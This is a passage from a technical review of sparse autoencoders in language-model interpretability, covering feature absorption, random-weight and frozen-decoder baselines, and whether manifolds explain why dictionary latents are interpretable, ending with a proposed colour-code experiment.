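Matryoshka SAEs address hierarchy more directly by requiring their smaller inner dictionaries to reconstruct activations on their own. If an inner dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the "dog" latent has to be active on labradors, which discourages absorption. *HiPACE* (2026) reports that Matryoshka designs did best at moderate L0 in SAEBench, a set of tests that includes one for absorption. The drawback, by the earlier calculation, is that a "dog" latent that has to cover labradors without a "labrador" latent will take on part of the "labrador" vector.

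Other remedies add information or weight errors differently. Tang and colleagues fix some latents to known directions, such as the average activations for labelled classes. On artificial data, a TopK SAE then recovered 87.6 per cent of the other features, up from 84.9 per cent. Cui and colleagues give more weight to the parts of an activation that seem to carry fewer features. In Pythia-160M, scores for how well a language model could describe the latents rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Neither result isolates the effect of correlation.

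### Which correlations matter

Correlation helps recovery when features exclude one another. Suppose seven features are each active on 10 per cent of inputs. Of the inputs that contain any of them, 71 per cent contain exactly one if the features are independent, compared with 100 per cent if they are mutually exclusive. Cui and colleagues' proof applies to the mutually exclusive case. If each of the seven weekdays has its own direction, the weekdays should therefore be easier to recover than seven unrelated features of the same frequency, provided that enough latents can be active to represent the rest of the text.

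Positive correlation makes little difference if each feature often occurs alone, the penalty is small and the SAE has enough active latents but few extra ones to represent combinations. It does harm when one of these conditions fails. Changing the training text can sometimes help. "December" and "Christmas" are correlated in ordinary writing, but a researcher can add passages about December business deadlines and about Christmas films released in July. These passages increase the training loss of an SAE that merges the two features. No such passages exist for "dog" and "labrador", because every labrador is a dog. Keeping those features separate requires a different training objective, or labels that specify which features to keep.

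## Do low-dimensional manifolds explain why dictionary features are interpretable?

Many SAE latents have a plain description, such as "legal terms" or "cold weather". This needs explaining because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents, not to produce latents that people can name. Manifolds are one possible reason. Another is that the network has discrete features and the SAE finds them. A third is that the descriptions come from the text and have little to do with the network. A single dictionary could contain latents of every kind, so the question is what share of them each explanation accounts for.

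### Four explanations

The usual explanation for why dictionary features are interpretable, the sparse-feature explanation, is that the network represents a very large number of properties, few of them present in any one input, and the SAE recovers their feature vectors. The best argument for it is that modeling language seems to require such features. A model that can recall an obscure historical fact must represent it somehow, but the fact is irrelevant to nearly all other text. Superposition is an efficient way to store rare facts, and if the model uses it, a method that decomposes activations into sparse sums should find them.

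According to the summary-variable explanation, the network computes with a few variables that are always active, and SAE features correspond to common combinations of their values. Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment supporting this explanation, in which a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers work out what the user wants and pass on fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers only do geometry with those numbers to produce shapes, so no part of them treats giraffes differently from other animals.

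Suppose we train an SAE on the second half, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal. It will probably find a latent for "giraffe" and another for "elephant", and a wider SAE may find one for "fat giraffe". The network also draws a unicorn if we set the fifty numbers to suit one, even if no unicorn appeared in training. A list of animals couldn't do that, so someone who reads the labels could wrongly conclude that the network has compressed a huge list of animals into a small space.

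The SAE learns latents for animals rather than for individual variables because this lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the fifty variables have perpendicular directions, and a giraffe's activation has length 1, shared equally among them. Each variable then has a value of 1/√50, or about 0.14. With one latent per variable, the penalty for reconstructing the giraffe is 50 × λ/√50, or about 7.1λ. With a single latent in the giraffe's direction, the penalty is λ.

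A more deflationary explanation is that dictionary features are interpretable because the input data is already clustered. Articles about football share one vocabulary and contracts share another, so texts form clusters before any network processes them. Any layer that roughly keeps similar inputs together will have clusters in its activations, and an SAE can find these even if no later layer uses them. In *stefanhex's shortform*, a thread of research notes, stefanhex found that PCA followed by clustering reconstructed activations about as well as basic SAEs did. On a quick look, each cluster seemed to have a single theme. But the network was trained, so the clusters could still be concepts it had learned.

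According to the patch explanation, latents are interpretable mainly because each one covers a small patch of a manifold, where nearby points have similar meanings. This makes a latent for "35 to 55 characters into the line" easy to describe, and a latent for 40 to 60 would be just as easy. In the animal network, by contrast, the names come from clusters of real animals. A random patch of the fifty-variable space might contain no animal that anyone has a word for.

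### Replies to the animal-drawing argument

A language model does many more things than the drawing network. Writing Rust code and parsing Latin call for different variables. If each of 1,000 tasks has fifty variables of its own, there are 50,000 in total, which is more than the number of dimensions in a layer. But only the fifty for the current task matter on any one input, so the network can store all 50,000 in superposition. The representation is then sparse across tasks but dense within each one, so an SAE is a reasonable tool for telling the tasks apart.

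Whether the dictionary also finds the right variables within a task depends on how many latents it has. Suppose λ = 0.1 and each latent takes the value that minimises the loss. A giraffe latent then lowers the loss on each giraffe by about 0.48 compared with the fifty-variable code. A latent for a yes-or-no feature that the dictionary lacks lowers the loss by about 0.90 whenever the feature is present, so the giraffe latent is the better addition only if giraffes are nearly twice as common as that feature. A narrow dictionary may therefore keep the fifty variables, while a wide one, which already covers the common features, gains more from adding latents for individual animals. A TopK SAE that allows fewer than fifty active latents can't use the fifty-variable code.

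*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) derives a similar division from a model of the data. In the model, possible inputs are sites on a high-dimensional grid, and valid inputs occupy a random subset of them. Neighbouring occupied sites form clusters, and the same function gives the right output throughout a cluster. "Context" features identify an input's cluster, so they are sparse, while "component" features locate the input within its cluster, so they are dense whenever that cluster is relevant.

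In Brill's model, the balance between features that distinguish clusters and component features depends on the share of occupied sites. Below a critical share, there are many separate clusters, which sparse dictionaries should distinguish well. Far above it, one giant cluster contains nearly everything, and the representation relies entirely on dense component features. Brill leaves open how to measure where a real dataset falls. The model also predicts that component features need about four dimensions and that loops are vanishingly rare, which fits poorly with the circles found for weekdays and months.

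Another reply is that most clusters in a network's activations should match concepts it has learned, because training it to predict text rewards representing almost any correlation that helps prediction. SAEs also favour clusters whose centres add up to the centres of other clusters. If the activations have clusters centred on y, z and y + z, and there is room for two latents, then latents for y and z cover all three. This advantage shrinks as dictionaries widen and add latents for combinations.

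Neither reply refutes the animal-drawing argument for a single task, because a network may learn that certain inputs belong together and still compute with other quantities.

### What each explanation predicts

Widening the dictionary is, in practice, a weak test of whether the network has a finite list of sparse features or summary variables. If the list is finite, new latents should eventually stop capturing new features. Summary variables can take any combination of values, so the SAE could keep splitting animals into narrower types, and the patches should shrink while keeping their order along the manifold. But a very wide dictionary also adds latents for combinations of discrete features, and these can look like ever finer types.

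Randomizing the weights is more informative because it removes what the network has learned but leaves the text unchanged. Clusters in the text should survive, while learned features, summary variables and most manifolds should disappear, except for structures already present in the input vectors. For example, if the learned token embeddings are kept, a random linear map turns a circle of months into an ellipse, which an SAE could tile as before. The curve of character counts could not survive, because attention heads have to build it.

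Testing new combinations of values, such as the unicorn, is another way to distinguish the explanations. Intervening on single latents also distinguishes them, because the explanations differ on what a single latent represents.

| Explanation | Wider dictionary | Random weights | New combination of values | Change to one latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | New features, then combinations | Only features of the raw input remain | Works if it is a sum of known features | Changes one property |
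| Summary variables | Ever narrower types | Named types disappear | Works for any setting of the variables | Changes many variables at once |
| Data clusters | Finer clusters of text | Little changes | No prediction | No reliable effect |
| Patches | Smaller patches, in order | Learned manifolds disappear | Works between known points, but not off the manifold | Works for small steps |

### SAEs on networks with random weights

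The earliest tests supported learned structure as the explanation. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer transformers and found that scores for automatic descriptions of latents differed clearly between the two, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025).

An early informal trial on Pythia-70m, a small open language model, suggested the same conclusion. With random weights, most latents were active on more than a tenth of tokens and showed no obvious pattern. The most interesting ones responded to a single token, such as "man". When the researchers kept the learned token embeddings and randomised the other weights, the best latents responded to small groups of related words, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

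Heap and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three random versions of each model:

- every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the learned token embeddings kept
- the original weights from before training.

A control experiment on the trained model replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so no token had a consistent vector.

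They then trained TopK SAEs on all the versions and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each latent from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, which agrees with the earlier trials.

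Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. A latent can get a high description score without being abstract, because "active on the word *man*" is an excellent description of a latent that is active on exactly that word.

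It is not surprising that a random network preserves single tokens. Suppose the input is a sparse sum, x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature vectors and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

This is a sparse sum with the same z and new feature vectors, the columns of WD. A random W with m rows typically changes the squared distance between two inputs by a fraction of about √(2/m). This is 6 per cent for Pythia-70m, which has 512 dimensions, and 2 per cent for Pythia-6.9b, which has 4,096, so wider random networks may preserve the clusters in their input better. Heap and colleagues suggest another reason why larger models score higher: their SAEs are larger and have more specific latents.

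Nonlinearities in a random network may also add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer network and found that SAEs could reconstruct the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. Their paper doesn't establish whether preserving sparsity or creating it matters more.

Language may be an easy case for a random network because many concepts already correspond to rare words. Board games are a harder case, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be sparse in the record of a game.

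Gerasimov and colleagues later measured agreement between training runs instead of description scores. They trained SAEs from different starting weights on a GPT-2 with random weights and compared the SAEs' latents. About half of the latents recurred in nearly every run on the trained GPT-2, but the share was far smaller on the random one across a wide range of matching thresholds, although automatic descriptions could still score well.

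This counts against a strong version of the data-cluster explanation, in which the clusters come from the text alone. SAEs should then find the same clusters in every run, whatever the network's weights. They don't, possibly because GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents. If a random network represents little beyond separate tokens, the SAE has to leave most of them out or combine them, and how it does so may depend on the starting weights.

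The random-network results support the data-cluster explanation for latents that respond to particular tokens, but provide little support for it for the more abstract latents in later layers.

### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the whole SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse, keeping a trained network and fixing parts of the SAE at random values. They used three baselines:

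- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary vectors stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each dictionary vector can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when latents are active stay random, while the thresholds and the dictionary vectors learn.

The main tests used SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an average of 160 active at once. The best baselines came close to the trained SAEs on every benchmark. In one test, a language model described each latent and then predicted which passages would activate it. For BatchTopK SAEs, its accuracy was 0.90 with the fully trained version and 0.88 with the soft-frozen one, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

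The soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. A random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given direction, so training can still align the vector with a direction far more closely than chance would. The encoder is also trained without this constraint, and it alone determines which passages activate a latent.

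Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit in steps, which shows how much this freedom matters. In the table, probing measures how well the best single latent identifies a concept such as the language of a text. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering the others.

| Minimum similarity to the random start | Largest learned component | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
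|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

As the limit on how far the vectors can move tightens, the editing score falls slowly, then drops sharply when they can't move at all. Even a small learned component therefore accounts for much of the editing score. The probing score barely changes with the limit, which suggests that it depends mostly on the encoder and the number of latents. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

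Interpretability dropped more when the encoder's directions were random instead. About 30 per cent of those latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Some latents were still easy to describe, such as one for words about kindness. A random direction in a trained network's activations can pick up real structure because the activations already separate many kinds of text.

### What parity on benchmarks shows

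The headline comparison uses the best baseline on each benchmark, but no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. Starting the frozen decoder from vectors with the same covariance as real activations raised its probing score to 0.69, close to the trained SAE's 0.72. However, this version explained only 57 per cent of the variance and scored 0.55 for editing. Its starting vectors also contained information about the trained network.

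An intervention that does nothing scores 0.5 on the editing benchmark, because the score averages success at changing a fact and success at leaving other facts alone. One task, for example, is to change the country that the model associates with Paris from France to Japan without changing the language people speak there. In layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, a baseline that reconstructed none of the variance and a fully trained SAE had similar scores (0.485 and 0.527), mostly because neither can edit facts.

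Small differences can also be real. Over three training runs per SAE, the fully trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

A good score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's features, because a heavily restricted SAE can score nearly as well. The similar scores also don't show that the trained dictionary lacks those features.

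Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known features. They generated activations from 3,200 random feature vectors in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found only 3 of the 3,200, while the fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 per cent.

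They then let the frequencies vary, from about three inputs in a million to six in a hundred. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

Recovery would look better to someone reading through active latents than it does in these percentages. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent. The sparse-feature explanation could therefore be right about many of the latents people see most often, even if the dictionary misses most of the network's features.

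The test is also demanding. Suppose an encoder had the correct dictionary and read each feature along its own vector. Random vectors in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, so twenty active features would add interference of roughly 0.5 to every reading. About fifty absent features would then have readings above 1, the typical value for an active feature. TopK's success shows that SAEs can still learn the vectors in the simpler case, but an SAE that fails here might not fail on a network with more dimensions.

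The features in this test were independent. On SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with structured correlations, the average similarity between each true feature and its best match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka when 20 latents were active. With 100 active, the averages were 0.83 and 0.38. TopK again did best, but it had no such advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions were about as competitive as those of the other designs.

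### Evidence from ordinary dictionaries

According to Brill's summary of earlier work, wider dictionaries find some entirely new features, split broad features into special cases and combine simpler features into specific concepts. The new features fit the sparse-feature explanation, but splitting and combining don't favour any one explanation.

A small set of summary variables can't explain a whole layer of a language model, although it might explain a single task. If fifty variables accounted for a whole layer, every useful dictionary vector would lie in a fifty-dimensional subspace. But the dictionary vectors of GPT-2's recurring latents fill about 80 per cent of its 768 dimensions.

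Some variables are dense, meaning active on most inputs, and SAEs do give a few of them their own latents. Several studies have reported latents active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, or even more than half. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that many of these reflect real computations. Examples include latents that track position in the text and latents that affect the entropy of the model's predictions (how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens). The animal-drawing argument is about groups of dense variables that a dictionary can replace with named combinations, so that fewer latents are active.

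Gerasimov and colleagues compared descriptions of stable and unstable latents. If unstable latents were mostly patches whose boundaries vary between runs, their descriptions should often mention ranges or degrees. Instead, 38.9 per cent contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3 per cent for stable latents. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1 per cent of descriptions for unstable latents and 32 per cent for stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88 per cent accuracy. These unstable latents look more like fragments of spelling and punctuation than pieces of meaningful manifolds.

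The stable latents are better candidates for the network's features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, these SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. This fits the sparse-feature explanation. But latents that represent patches of a manifold can recur too, as those for ranges of character counts did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

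### Three claims that are often merged

"Manifolds explain interpretability" can mean that manifolds exist in a network's activations, that latents are interpretable because they cover parts of manifolds, or that these latents are the quantities the network computes with. People often present evidence for one of these claims as support for another.

The best-supported claim is that manifolds exist. Researchers have found ordered curves for months, years and character counts, sometimes with shapes that a theory had predicted. In Llama, however, the weekdays form separate clusters rather than a continuous ring.

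There is good evidence that manifolds make some latents interpretable. Ten latents in Haiku cover successive ranges of the character count, and latents in Llama respond to the cold and hot ends of the temperature curve. We don't know what share of a dictionary's latents are interpretable for this reason. Engels and colleagues found few examples when they searched GPT-2, but they may have missed many. Other latents, such as one for legal terms, may be interpretable without a manifold.

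The claim that networks compute with the latents has the weakest support. In the line-breaking study, attention heads rotate the whole curve of character counts at once, so the ten latents describe the curve but are not the parts of the mechanism. A network can also represent a manifold without using it, as Llama does with the circle of months when it adds months.

Latents are also less separate in a reconstruction than a list of names suggests. The squared length of a reconstructed activation is

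‖x̂‖² = Σᵢ zᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ zᵢzⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ),

for dictionary vectors of length 1, leaving aside the constant offset. The second sum would be zero if latents that are active together had perpendicular vectors. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measured it in SAEs for Pythia-160M. When the encoder and decoder could use different directions, as in most SAEs, the positive and negative terms together amounted to 40 to 50 per cent of the average squared length. After they partly cancelled, 15 to 25 per cent remained.

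Overlap on this scale could come from correlated features with similar vectors or from redundant latents on one manifold, so it doesn't favour either explanation. Because of this overlap, changing one latent usually moves the activation along directions that other active latents share. Costa and Tolooshams caution that their measure does not by itself show whether latents are interpretable or affect the network's behaviour.

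### An experiment to separate the explanations

Telling sparse features, summary variables and patches apart requires changing which values occur in the data while keeping the network fixed. Colour is a suitable subject. Llama-3.1-8B can name colours from numerical codes, and these codes cover every shade, including ones without a common name. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Record activations for colour codes in varied sentences. One set of codes bunches around common colours, such as red and brown, and the other spreads evenly over all colours.
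2. Train several SAEs on each set, mixed with ordinary text, changing only their starting weights. Keep the dictionaries narrow, so that they have few latents to spare for combinations.
3. Describe the colour latents and test the descriptions on new codes. Do the same for arbitrary patches of colour of the same size.
4. Find a direction for lightness using every hue except green, then use it to make greens lighter or darker. Compare the results with adding single latents.

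| Measurement | Sparse features | Summary variables | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents from evenly spread colours | The same few colours in every run | Vary between runs and are hard to describe | Vary between runs but are easy to describe |
| Arbitrary patches of colour | Harder to describe than latents | Hard to describe | As easy to describe as latents |
| Lightness direction applied to greens | Needn't work | Works across the whole range | Works for small changes |

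If Llama has a feature vector for each of a few basic colours, a code for teal should activate both "blue" and "green", and spreading the colour codes evenly shouldn't change the dictionary much. If dictionary features can be named because some combinations of variables are common, they should become harder to name when all combinations are equally common, but they should stay easy to name if the names come from how the manifold itself is ordered.

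A patch of colour space may be easier to describe than a patch of a fifty-variable space, because colour has only three coordinates. The Llama results would need to be compared with results from small networks whose workings are known, including an animal-drawing network with a real fifty-number bottleneck. If some combinations, such as horned horses, were left out of that network's training data, it could also be used for the unicorn test. That test is hard to run on a language model, which has probably seen most combinations people can describe.
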